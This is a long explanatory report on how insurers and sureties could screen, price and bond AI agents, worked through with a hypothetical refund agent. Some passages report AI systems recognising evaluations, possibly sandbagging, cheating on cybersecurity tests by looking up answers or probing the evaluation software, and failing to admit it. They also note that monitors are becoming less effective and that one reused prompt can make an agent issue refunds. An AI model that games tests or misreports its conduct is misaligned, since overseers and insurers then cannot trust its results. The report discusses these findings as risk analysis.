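Suppose a tester puts 3,000 questions to the refund agent and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The agent may be much more reliable than this, but the tests can't prove it. If it handles a million conversations a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures, which would cost $500,000 at $500 each. Lowering the bound to ten failures per million conversations would take about 300,000 tests with no failures.

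The underwriter should also ask how many times the vendor took the test. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of a clean run. If the vendor can try three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 14%.

The calculation only works if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Dattani describes running the same tests thousands of times, which helps because a model can answer the same question differently. But if the 3,000 tests consist of 30 questions asked 100 times each, the tester has sampled only 30 situations. If the agent always fails in some situations and never in others, the upper bound is nearly 10%, not 0.1%.

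ElevenLabs' 5,000 simulations were spread over six areas of risk. If they were split equally, finding no failures in one area would give an upper bound of about 0.36% on the failure rate there. The simulations were also adversarial, so their failure rate could be quite different from the rate among ordinary callers. Meyer said that AIUC chooses a mix of scenarios it thinks represents what the agent will meet in production and runs enough of them for statistical significance. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on how well AIUC has guessed the mix.

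Munich Re's aiSure needs a slightly different calculation, because a guarantee of 99% accuracy allows some mistakes. If the agent makes six mistakes in 1,000 tests, its observed error rate is 0.6%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.2%, so the agent could still be falling short of the guarantee. The bound stays below 1% only if the agent makes four mistakes or fewer.

### Updates, unusual users and attackers

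Even a well-designed test may be a poor guide to how a system will behave next month. If the vendor had switched to a new model the night before the refund agent started inventing its policy, the 3,000 clean tests would have been run on a model no longer in use. The failures also weren't independent, since one fault produced the same wrong answer 2,000 times.

Real users can also differ from the ones the tester imagined. Suppose 2% of conversations are in a language that the tests left out, and the agent fails in 5% of those. It would then fail 1,000 times in a million conversations, even if it never failed in any of the others.

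The risk from attackers is even harder to estimate, because they don't send random messages. Once someone finds a sentence that reliably gets the AI to issue a refund, thousands of people can copy it. A failure that would occur once in a million ordinary conversations could then occur every time someone uses that sentence. A clean red-team report shows only that one team, with limited time and access, didn't find such a sentence.

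### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that its models had done this in some scenarios, and that models might deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", on tests of dangerous abilities.

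An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation. The model may have considered this without changing its behavior, so the figure doesn't show that the results were wrong. But it makes good results weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

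More tests won't solve this problem, because if an agent behaves well only when it suspects a test, even 300,000 clean results won't show how often it fails in real use. The refund agent is probably a fairly easy case, because a tester can closely copy real customer conversations. Tests of rare and dangerous behavior are much harder to disguise. Anthropic has started building some test scenarios from real internal transcripts, but says its methods for measuring whether models recognize tests are imperfect.

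Models can also cheat on evaluations. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an AISI study that put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software. When AISI asked them about it, their answers acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time. An underwriter therefore needs to know how a coding agent got a high score. AIUC's submission recommends checking records of what an agent did and treating its account of its reasoning as unverified.

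### What an outsider could establish about Anthropic

These problems are worst for companies that train the most capable models, where the feared loss may be an unprecedented catastrophe. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct.

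An underwriter might be less reassured by METR's reasons for agreeing, which were mainly the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. A policy usually lasts a year, and Anthropic could release several models with greater capabilities in that time. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

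Access still made a difference, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An insurer relying on an application form or the public report would have missed this. But METR's access didn't produce anything like a failure rate, and an insurer considering a policy for catastrophic harm would have to decide without one.

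### Offer, conditions or refusal

The underwriter now has enough information to decide whether to insure the refund agent. If the vendor keeps no logs and can't say who is responsible for the agent, the insurer should decline. If the tests go well but the agent can pay unlimited refunds, the insurer might offer the $2 million on condition that a clerk approves anything over $200 and the vendor keeps its answer filter switched on. The test results can also affect the premium. A surety would look at many of the same facts but care more about whether the vendor could repay it.

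An insurer can't rely on a certificate alone, because the same agent can be a good risk in one use and a bad risk in another. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that summarizes a law firm's internal documents with one that trades for a brokerage. They also suggest auditing in two rounds, so that applicants have time to fix problems. Applicants that don't fix them could face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal.

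Strict screening can be hard to sustain. If one insurer demands eight weeks of tests and another asks for a two-page form, even a careful vendor may prefer the form. Trout and colleagues worry that when insurers compete hard for customers, they will loosen their screening in a race to the bottom. They hope a common standard would set a minimum, though insurers would still have to turn away applicants who fell below it.

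### Checks during the policy

AIUC reruns its technical tests every quarter and requires companies to renew their certification every year. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on an annual form, but they can still miss a failure as fast as that of the refund agent, which caused its whole loss between a Friday and a Monday.

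The insurer can require a new test whenever something important changes. AIUC's submission lists possible triggers, including a new model version, different instructions, extra tools or permissions, and a new group of customers. AIUC usually favors retesting only what the change could affect, which would keep the cost down for a vendor that updates its agent often. The insurer depends on the vendor to report the change, but the vendor may not know about it if the developer altered the model.

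Trout and colleagues propose that insurers get information about a vendor directly from its model providers and cloud companies. These firms can often see which model version the vendor is using, whether it has switched off a content filter, and how often its agent moves money. With the vendor's permission, they could share some of this with the insurer, much as a device in a car reports how someone drives. The insurer might then learn soon after the vendor changes models and promptly ask for a test.

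The vendor could also have a second AI model watch the refund agent and block suspicious actions. Underwriters should be careful about how much credit they give for this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected. A monitor that worked when the insurer issued the policy may need retesting whenever the vendor upgrades the agent it watches.

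## Setting the price of an AI policy

An underwriter who decides to offer cover then has to set the premium. Insurers usually start from what similar customers have claimed in the past, but they have no such history for AI agents, as Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, point out. The underwriter instead has to estimate how often people use the agent, how often it makes a harmful error, how many errors lead to claims, and what a claim costs. The insurer then adds money for bad years and for its own expenses:

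Premium = (uses × error rate × share of errors that become claims × average claim + additions for risk) ÷ (1 − expense share)

### Pricing the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent's vendor passes the screening but asks for a $5 million limit. The agent has a million conversations a year across all the retailers that use it. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
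| Harmful errors per year | 1,000,000 ÷ 50,000 | 20 |
| Claims per year | 10% of 20 | 2 |
| Expected loss | 2 × $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Addition for uncertainty | Underwriter's judgment | $20,000 |
| Addition for a loss of the whole limit | 0.1% × $5,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Total before expenses | | $105,000 |
| Premium | $105,000 ÷ 0.70 | $150,000 |

Actual claims will vary widely around the $80,000. If claims arrive independently, there is about a 14% chance of none in a year and about the same chance of four or more. The $20,000 allows for the underwriter's estimates being too low and helps pay for capital, which is the money an insurer has to keep available for bad years. The insurer would need far more capital, and would add a larger charge for accumulation risk, if one fault could make it pay the whole limit on many policies in the same year.

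Commissions, staff and other expenses take 30% of the premium, so the insurer divides $105,000 by 0.70 to get a premium of $150,000. Adding 30% to $105,000 would give $136,500, which would leave only $95,550 after expenses.

The premium is 15 cents per conversation, or 3% of the limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for technology errors and omissions cover. The vendor would therefore pay about the same rate as the riskier buyers of ordinary technology cover.

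The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the agent makes three harmful errors per 50,000 conversations instead of one, the insurer should expect six claims totaling $240,000, which is more than the premium. The right price would have been about $379,000.

Xu and colleagues have a more formal way to charge for bad years. Their premium is (1 + *θ*) × expected loss + *λ* × CVaR, where CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and the insurer chooses *θ* and *λ*. When they tested this on simulated customers with a heavy charge for the worst cases, premiums covered claims and administrative costs 79.8% of the time, up from 4.5%. But fewer customers bought cover, which limits how much an insurer can protect itself by charging more.

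### Test scores instead of claims

Trout and colleagues suggest using test results in place of missing claims data, and according to Hindustan Times, insurers often do this already. Tests have an advantage over claims because they measure the vendor's current agent. An average of past claims would also include older versions and other companies' agents.

But tests can't easily establish an error rate as low as one in 50,000. Even after the 3,000 clean tests in the screening example, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, the insurer would expect $4 million in claims, and the formula would give a premium larger than the $5 million limit. Ruling out the tripled rate with 95% confidence would take about 50,000 clean tests, and supporting the rate in the table would take about 150,000.

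Test scores are better for comparing applicants than for setting the general level of prices. If one agent makes five mistakes on 10,000 hard questions and another makes 50, the second agent's vendor should probably pay more, even though neither score is the error rate in ordinary conversations. The underwriter still needs a starting price to adjust, and for now must set it largely by judgment.

The average claim is easier to estimate because insurers can use data on losses that didn't involve AI. A burnt flat costs the same to repair whether a clerk or an AI agent gave the bad advice. Trout and colleagues add that red teaming can help with the largest losses. If testers can't make the agent pay out more than $200 at a time, for example, the underwriter can worry less about a single large refund. The share of errors that become claims is harder to estimate because it depends on whether customers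 notice the mistake and complain.

### Permissions, sector and safeguards

Underwriters can also adjust the price for features of an AI system whose effects they can't measure exactly. In Trout and colleagues' formula, the insurer multiplies the expected loss by factors for the system's design and sector. An agent that gives financial advice would have a higher factor than one that tracks a shop's stock, because its mistakes can lead to larger losses and regulatory action.

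Suppose the vendor agrees that a clerk will approve every refund over $200, and the underwriter thinks this will reduce expected claims by 20%. The expected loss falls to $64,000 and the premium to about $127,000. Discounts of this size have precedents. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers' premiums have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports.

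The underwriter has to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If the AI agent was tested with an answer filter on, its score already includes the benefit of the filter, so a further discount for the filter would make the policy too cheap.

Charging every customer the same price would make an insurer's prices less accurate. Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 agent tasks for four kinds of customer. When the insurer knew only which AI product the customer used, its prices were wrong by an average of $17,700 per task. When it also knew the customer, the task and what the agent had done, the average error fell to $569. The single price also led to adverse selection, as low-risk customers gradually left.

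The $569 figure probably makes the pricing look better than it is, because Xu and colleagues simulated the losses with their own rules, which used much of the same information as the prices. The result is stronger evidence that uniform prices drive away safe customers than that insurers could price real agents this accurately.

### How much weight to give early claims

After a year, the insurer has some claims to compare with its estimate. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual next step, called credibility adjustment, in which the insurer updates its rate as relevant experience accumulates. The new estimate is a weighted average:

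New estimate = *Z* × the customer's own claim rate + (1 − *Z*) × the earlier estimate

*Z* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the amount of experience, in millions of conversations, and *K* is the amount at which the customer's own record deserves as much weight as the earlier estimate. *K* equals the random variation in a typical customer's results divided by the variation in underlying risk between customers. If customers differ greatly in risk, *K* is small and the insurer should learn quickly from each one's record.

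Suppose *K* is three million conversations and the vendor has six claims in its first year instead of two. *Z* is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25, so the new estimate is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 claims a year. The premium rises to about $207,000. After a year without claims, the estimate would fall only to 1.5 and the premium to about $121,000. Limiting the reduction is sensible because the vendor had a 14% chance of having no claims that year even if the original estimate was right.

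An insurer needs many comparable customers to calculate *K*, but AI insurers have few. If *K* were one million instead of three, the same six claims would raise the estimate to four.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied the formula to 648 reported crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in four American cities. The cars had 2.90 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 5.59 across all four cities. *Z* for Phoenix was 0.455, which gave a blended rate of 4.37 crashes per million miles. Phoenix's own record therefore received less than half the weight, even with 134 crashes over 47 million miles. A vendor with two claims a year will need a long time to build a record that receives much weight.

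### Why past claims age quickly

The credibility formula assumes that a customer's underlying risk stays roughly the same. Human drivers change slowly enough for this assumption to hold, but Jang points out that each new release of driverless software changes the risk abruptly. Jang's model estimated larger differences between software versions than between cities, although it compared only three versions.

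The refund agent has the same problem. After three years and three million conversations, *Z* would be 0.5. If the vendor then switched to a new model, the underwriter might decide that the old conversations were only 20% as informative as before. *Z* would fall to about 0.17, and the vendor would lose most of the benefit of its good record.

Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Claims can also take years to settle, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model involved. They conclude that insurers can't follow their usual approach of selling a little cover, collecting claims data and then expanding.

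This is probably too pessimistic for small, frequent claims. An insurer with 500 customers like the vendor would expect about 1,000 claims a year, so it could notice a tripled claim rate within weeks if customers reported their losses promptly. Data on the cost of a claim should also stay accurate longer than data on how often the agent fails, since a new model doesn't change the price of repairing a flat. Rare, large losses are harder because the model could change many times before the insurer saw one.

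### Deductibles and sublimits

A deductible lowers the premium by an amount that depends on the size of the claims. Suppose half the vendor's claims cost $10,000 and half cost $70,000, so the average is still $40,000. With a $20,000 deductible, the insurer pays nothing on the small claims and $50,000 on each large one. Its expected loss falls from $80,000 to $50,000, and the premium falls to about $107,000. The vendor saves $43,000 on the premium and expects to pay $30,000 more in claims itself.

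The policy has to specify whether the deductible applies to each customer or to each fault. If it applied to each customer, the insurer would pay none of the $1 million refund loss, because each customer lost only $500. If the whole weekend counted as one loss, the insurer would pay $980,000. Trout and colleagues recommend settling this in the policy, for example by stating whether similar false answers from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

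A sublimit caps the payout for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, insurers are adding sublimits for AI when customers renew their policies. If a retailer's $5 million policy paid at most $250,000 for errors by AI agents, the retailer would bear at least $750,000 of the refund loss.

Sublimits are most useful to an insurer when it can't estimate the chance of a disaster. The price in the table includes $5,000 for a 0.1% chance of losing $5 million. If the true chance is 1%, the insurer should have included $50,000. A $500,000 sublimit would reduce that to $5,000.

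### Changing the price during the policy

A premium can become too low as use grows, even if the agent is as reliable as before. If the vendor's agent has three million conversations in a year instead of one million, expected claims triple to $240,000. Insurers often use a customer's revenue as a rough measure of its activity, but revenue may barely change when a company moves an agent from a trial to full use. Trout and colleagues prefer to charge for actual use. For example, the vendor could pay $150,000 at the start and about 11 cents for each conversation beyond the first million.

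The insurer could also change the price when the agent changes. Suppose a test halfway through the year shows that a new model has tripled the error rate. The insurer would expect another $80,000 in claims over the remaining six months and need about $114,000 in extra premium. The vendor might prefer to go back to the old model.

Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* suggests that constant monitoring could partly replace missing claims history, and that insurers might impose larger deductibles or lower sublimits on companies that lack such monitoring. Monitoring would help the insurer notice a rise in errors, but it wouldn't show how many of those errors will lead to claims.

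Frequent price changes also make insurance less useful to the vendor that buys it. If the premium rises after every bad test, the vendor still bears much of the risk it bought insurance to avoid. A reasonable compromise would be to state in the policy which changes allow a new price and how far the premium can rise before renewal.

### The winner's curse

Competition can make the price too low even if insurers' estimates are right on average. Suppose the true expected loss on the vendor's application is $80,000, but five insurers estimate it at $40,000, $60,000, $80,000, $100,000 and $120,000. Each uses the same additions and 30% for expenses. The insurer with the lowest estimate offers about $93,000 and wins.

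After expenses, the winner has $65,000 to pay claims. It should expect to pay $85,000, including the allowance for a rare full-limit loss, so it loses $20,000 a year on average. This is the winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates the risk tends to get the business. Unlike adverse selection, it can happen even if the applicant hides nothing. A sensible insurer would raise its bid when it has many competitors or when their estimates are likely to differ widely.

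Underpricing is a bigger risk in new markets. Trout expects insurers to charge less to gain customers and collect claims data, then wait and see. Because claims arrive late, the insurer with the lowest prices may look successful for several years.

Cyber insurance shows how widely insurers' results can differ. Trout and colleagues report claims as a share of premiums for the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The gap between the best and worst quarters of these groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. Some of the worst performers may have underestimated the risk, but they may also have screened their customers badly.

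### Whether insurers can price AI risk yet

Some insurers doubt that they can price AI policies. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that the insurer Mosaic described AI as too much of a "black box" for liability to be established.

CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk, though it lists loss frequency among the three in one passage and average loss in another. It adds that losses have ranged from about C$800 for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's settlement, and argues that "the premium is a guess" without a stable average.

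That comparison is misleading because CSIS attributes both losses to AI systems confidently producing false content, but Anthropic's settlement was about copyright. An insurer covering the refund agent can exclude copyright claims, so it doesn't need an average across all kinds of AI loss.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which CSIS also cites, raises the stronger objection that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restrict access to some of their most capable models and public benchmarks no longer distinguish well between the best ones. Incident databases don't solve this problem. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Martin Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database, but warned against treating those figures as estimates of insured losses.

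The usual reply is that insurers have priced other new risks with judgment and scenarios. An underwriter might list several ways the refund agent could fail badly and estimate the chance and cost of each. A one-in-200 chance of a $1 million loss, for example, would add $5,000 to the premium before expenses. Another underwriter could reasonably choose one in 50, which would add $20,000. Eling recommends scenario-based pricing, along with narrow cover and cautious limits that would make such disagreements less costly.

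Trout argues that cyber insurers priced disasters fairly well, because their claims came to only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, when two large cyberattacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses. But the insurers may have charged too much, since Trout gives 40% to 60% as the normal target and treats ratios below 40% as a sign of overpricing. The 32.4% also leaves out some of the losses from the attacks, known as silent cyber losses, which fell under other kinds of policy.

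The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff draw a less favorable lesson from cyber insurance. According to Trout, they doubt that insurers will be able to price the technical differences between AI companies, but accept that premiums can reflect a company's size and sector. Trout adds that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing how much to discount the premium for it.

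Trout reviewed past cases and found that insurers did much better with risks they had recognized but couldn't measure than with risks they had never considered. The refund agent's risks are mostly recognized ones, and the insurer can limit its payouts for the others. Xu and colleagues likewise restrict their method to agents with defined jobs and limited permissions, and don't claim that it could price coverage for an agent free to set its own goals.

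Policies for the developers of the most capable models are much harder to price. After talking to insurers, Trout expected that a few might offer these developers up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe coverage, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. For a $200 million policy, the premium would be $12 million to $20 million a year, based mostly on judgment.

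## Qualifying an AI company for a surety bond

Because a surety tries to avoid losses rather than charge for them, most of its work is deciding which companies to approve.

Suppose a large retailer won't buy the refund agent unless the vendor provides a $1 million bond. The vendor is the principal, and the retailer is the obligee.

### Defining the obligation

The surety's underwriter starts with the contract between the two companies, because a surety generally owes no more than the principal does. In the earlier example, the contract capped the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or $120,000. A $1 million bond guaranteeing that contract would pay the retailer at most $120,000. To recover more, the retailer would have to negotiate a higher cap.

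The promise also has to be specific. If the vendor promised that its agent would "answer accurately", the two companies could argue over every vague answer. A better promise would be to repay the retailer within 30 days, up to $1 million, for any refund it gives because the agent made an offer that the written refund policy doesn't allow. The retailer could prove a breach with a transcript, the policy and an unpaid invoice.

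Insurance covers accidents, whereas a bond can cover bad work or a broken contract, according to *The Distinction Between Suretyship and Insurance*, a post from the law firm Wright, Constable & Skeen. Insurers usually avoid promising to pay whenever a vendor chooses not to, because such a policy would create moral hazard.

### Character, capacity and capital

The underwriter next examines the vendor's character, capacity and capital. For construction firms, this means checking references, credit history, relevant experience, equipment and bank credit. *The Importance of Surety Bonds in Construction* adds that the surety must be satisfied that the contractor is profitable, deals fairly and keeps its promises.

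The underwriter would judge the character of the refund agent's vendor partly by whether it pays its debts and whether it told customers promptly about past failures. To judge capacity, the underwriter might ask whether the vendor has served a retailer this large and whether anyone could switch the agent off outside business hours.

Capital is the vendor's biggest problem. Suppose it has $900,000 in cash and other assets it can soon turn into cash, and owes $600,000 within a year. The difference, $300,000, is its working capital. The *Surety Insurance Pricing Guide* from hyperexponential, which sells pricing software to insurers, calls working capital the most important continuous financial variable in underwriting construction bonds. This vendor couldn't repay the surety for a $1 million claim, so the surety would probably refuse the full bond even if the AI agent had passed every test.

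Start-ups can be hard to approve even when they have plenty of cash. A vendor with $5 million from investors that loses $400,000 a month will run out of money in about a year. If the bond lasts two years, the surety is relying on investors to put in more.

### Limits per bond and in total

Sureties compare a new construction job with the largest one the contractor has finished, and they could judge an AI vendor the same way. If the vendor's agents have never handled more than 50,000 conversations a month and a new retail client expects a million, the surety might offer a $200,000 bond at first and raise the limit after a good year.

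The surety also needs a limit on the vendor's combined bonds. If 20 retailers each wanted a $200,000 bond, the surety would have guaranteed $4 million for a company with $300,000 in working capital. A contractor's projects can fail together if it runs out of money, but a badly built wall on one site doesn't normally cause bad walls on the others. One faulty update to the refund agent, however, could break the vendor's promise to all 20 retailers in a weekend, so the surety might stop at three bonds.

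According to hyperexponential, a surety that takes over a failed construction project can spend more than the penal sum to finish it. For the same reason, a surety would be wise to promise the retailers only money and leave someone else to run the agent.

### Indemnity and collateral

The vendor then signs the indemnity agreement. The surety usually wants related companies or the owners to sign as well, and treats the agreement as a condition of the bond rather than a way to earn a discount.

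*Sen. Justice Must Cover Coal Cos.' $25M Surety Bond Debt* (Patti, 2026) reports that an American appeals court ordered Senator Jim Justice to pay a surety more than $25 million because he had personally promised to cover collateral and overdue premiums if his coal companies didn't. An AI founder's promise may be worth much less to a surety. If most of the founder's wealth is shares in the vendor, the failure that bankrupts the vendor also leaves the founder unable to repay the surety. A promise from a rich parent company would be better.

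If the surety still has doubts, it can ask for collateral, which is money or property it can take if the vendor doesn't repay it. The collateral is often a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on demand. A surety holding $1 million in cash against a $1 million bond takes very little risk, but the vendor can't use that cash for anything else and might do just as well to deposit it with the retailer.

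### Watching the principal

After issuing the bond, the surety keeps checking the principal's finances and may ask the obligee how the work is going. It could also require an AI vendor to notify it of new models and serious failures.

A surety that receives bad news about an AI company can refuse to issue any more bonds for it. Canceling an existing bond is harder, but a retailer using the company's AI agent should check the cancellation terms before accepting a bond. The bond would be nearly worthless if the surety could cancel it as soon as the agent started making up refund policies, and owe nothing for the resulting losses.

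### Why approval matters more than price

The construction brochure's range of 0.5% to 3% of the contract price also appears in the Surety Information Office's *10 Things You Should Know About Surety Bonds* (2005), so published rates seem to have changed little over the years. The following example applies them to two vendors with invented risks, each of which wants a $1 million bond:

| | Strong vendor | Weak vendor |
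|---|---|---|
| Chance that the surety has to pay $1 million this year | 0.5% | 10% |
| Share of the payment it fails to recover | 30% | 80% |
| Expected loss | $1,500 | $80,000 |
| Premium | $10,000 (1%) | $30,000 (3%) |
| Expected result before expenses | $8,500 gain | $50,000 loss |

Even at the top construction rate, the surety loses $50,000 on the weak vendor, which cancels the gains from about six strong ones. It could charge more than 8%, but the vendors most willing to pay that would be the ones no other surety had approved. Refusing the weak vendor improves the surety's results far more than changing the rate.

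This is why the Surety Information Office, a trade body, describes the premium as "primarily a fee for prequalification services". American courts have also compared a bond to standby credit, because the surety lends the principal its financial strength. The premium also has to cover losses when the surety misjudges a principal.

*10 Things You Should Know About Surety Bonds* reports that sureties had paid nearly $9 billion for failed contractors since 1992, half of it in the last three years of that period. Average annual payments in those three years were therefore more than three times what they had been before.

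More recently, the American surety business earned a net profit margin above 30% in every year from 2014 to 2024, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best cited by hyperexponential. Unless investment income was large, claims, expenses and taxes together must have taken less than about 70% of premiums. The loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) was more than four percentage points lower in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024.

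A surety shouldn't expect the same results from AI vendors. Sureties lose more when credit is scarce and struggling companies can't borrow. Many AI start-ups rely on the same investors, so a fall in funding could leave many of them unable to repay their sureties at the same time.

### California's rules for driverless cars

California already accepts surety bonds for one kind of AI system, autonomous vehicles. Before deploying them on public roads, a manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. It can use insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance, meaning evidence that it can pay from its own resources. *Financial Requirements for a Permit to Deploy Autonomous Vehicles on Public Roads*, in the California Code of Regulations, has allowed all three since April 2018, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 *Order to Adopt* keeps them.

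The bond guarantees that the manufacturer will pay final court judgments for death, injury or property damage from a collision. California Code of Regulations' *Surety Bond* (2014) sets the penal sum at $5 million. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist and a court awards her $2 million. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt before paying, she can collect from the surety, but only once the judgment is final, which may take years.

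The $5 million bond doesn't increase with the size of the fleet, so three unpaid judgments of $2 million each would exceed it even if the manufacturer ran a thousand cars. The bond also wouldn't help a passenger who missed a flight because the car stalled, since the passenger would have lost only money.

The DMV finalized much stricter rules on 28 April 2026. Manufacturers must now submit a safety case, a document that explains how the vehicle operates and gives evidence that it is safe. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog from the law firm Covington, the safety case must address at least 14 areas. The DMV evaluates it, with outside experts if necessary, and can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the vehicle doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, which gives the DMV a lot of discretion. The DMV can also revoke permits.

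A light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial deployment. That is too few to establish a crash rate, because a manufacturer would expect only about half a crash over that distance at the rate in Jang's study of Waymo, 5.59 crashes per million miles. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the rest of the safety case.

Under these rules, the regulator judges whether the car is safe enough, and the surety judges whether the manufacturer will pay. The surety could reasonably approve a $5 million bond for a manufacturer with billions in the bank without reading the safety case, so California would be wrong to treat the bond as evidence that the car is safe.

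### Which other AI promises a surety could guarantee

A surety could follow the same procedure for other promises by AI companies, as long as any breach would be clear, its cost would be measurable, and the principal is able to do what it promised.

| Promise | Clear breach? | Measurable cost? | Can the principal do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay final judgments | Yes | Yes, the unpaid amount | Yes, if it has the money |
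| Keep stated safeguards switched on | Yes, with reliable logs | Only if the contract sets a sum | Yes |
| Report incidents by a deadline | Often disputed | Only if the contract or law sets a sum | Yes |
| Withdraw a faulty model | Yes, after a specific order | Partly | Only if it still controls the model |

There is no market for surety bonds on AI obligations other than those for vehicles, although a surety may have written one privately. California's bond is only for vehicles, and the AI products from Munich Re, AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are insurance.

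A company's promise to pay final judgments is the easiest to guarantee, because a court has already decided who owes what. A state could require a bond for this promise from companies whose AI agents give medical advice, for example. If a company became insolvent, the bond would cover patients' judgments up to the penal sum, but it would do little for people who couldn't afford to sue.

**Keeping safeguards switched on** is also a good candidate for a bond if the promise is narrow enough. The vendor could promise that a clerk must approve any refund over $200 and that its answer filter will check every message. Reliable logs would show a breach. The loss is harder to establish, because the filter might be off for an hour without hurting anyone. The contract could set a sum, such as $5,000 for each day the filter is off, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather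 than an estimate of the loss. The vendor should promise only what it controls, which includes keeping its own filter running but not whether the developer changes the underlying model.

**Reporting incidents** costs a company little, so almost any principal could do it. If the vendor promises to report serious failures within three days of discovering them, a dispute would probably be about when it discovered the failure and whether the failure was serious. The retailer may also never learn about a failure that the vendor hides. An ordinary fine would work about as well as a bond unless the company might go bankrupt before paying it.

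Whether a developer can withdraw a faulty model depends on how it supplied the model. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, and a regulator can check that it did. The bond could then pay for a temporary replacement if the developer failed to provide one. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't recall the copies, so no sensible surety would guarantee its withdrawal. Someone also has to decide that the model is faulty. A bond that pays if the developer doesn't obey a regulator's written withdrawal order within 24 hours would lead to fewer disputes than one that requires the developer to withdraw "unsafe" models.

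A general promise that a model will never cause a catastrophe would fail all these tests. People might disagree about what the model had caused, nobody could reliably estimate the damage in advance, and the developer couldn't be sure of keeping the promise.

### Careful firms refused and careless firms approved

A bond requirement could shut out companies whose AI systems are safe. A vendor with $300,000 in working capital may have excellent logs, a well-tested agent and a clerk who checks every large refund, but a surety can't rely on it to repay a $1 million claim. A rival with $1 billion in cash might get the bond easily without any of those safeguards, because it could repay the surety even if its agent failed every month.

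Sureties assess a firm's competence as well as its finances. In construction, a careless firm wastes materials, misses deadlines and eventually loses money, so checking its competence also helps the surety predict whether it will go bankrupt. The link between competence and solvency is probably weaker for AI companies. A careless developer can grow quickly while its customers and the public bear most of the harm, and its accounts may look healthy until a very large claim arrives.

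US federal rules require offshore drilling companies to provide security for the eventual removal of wells and platforms. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that opponents of a new rule argued it would hurt smaller drillers most, because large companies with good credit or big oil reserves could avoid posting more security. If an AI law exempted companies with strong credit, start-ups could likewise have to pay for bonds while the largest developers paid nothing.

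A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring smaller bonds for agents with narrow permissions. If the refund agent could not promise or pay more than $50,000 in total before a person reviewed its work, the vendor would need a much smaller bond. The regulator would still need a separate safety review for the rich but careless company.

### The W&T Offshore dispute

After a company qualifies for a bond, the surety may still demand collateral. W&T Offshore, an oil and gas producer in the Gulf of Mexico, had $450 million in surety bonds covering the cost of removing its wells and platforms. After the federal government issued a new rule in 2024, W&T's sureties demanded about $250 million in collateral. One of them, U.S. Fire, had issued about $93.5 million in bonds and demanded the same amount in cash, according to W&T's disclosures.

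W&T sued in December 2024, accusing the sureties of colluding to raise premiums and collateral. It argued that no change in its finances justified the demands. According to Business Insurance's *Insurers denied $105 million in collateral from Texas oil driller*, the sureties cited the new rule, which required the industry to provide about $6.9 billion in additional security. The government never fully implemented the rule, and the Trump administration has proposed rolling it back.

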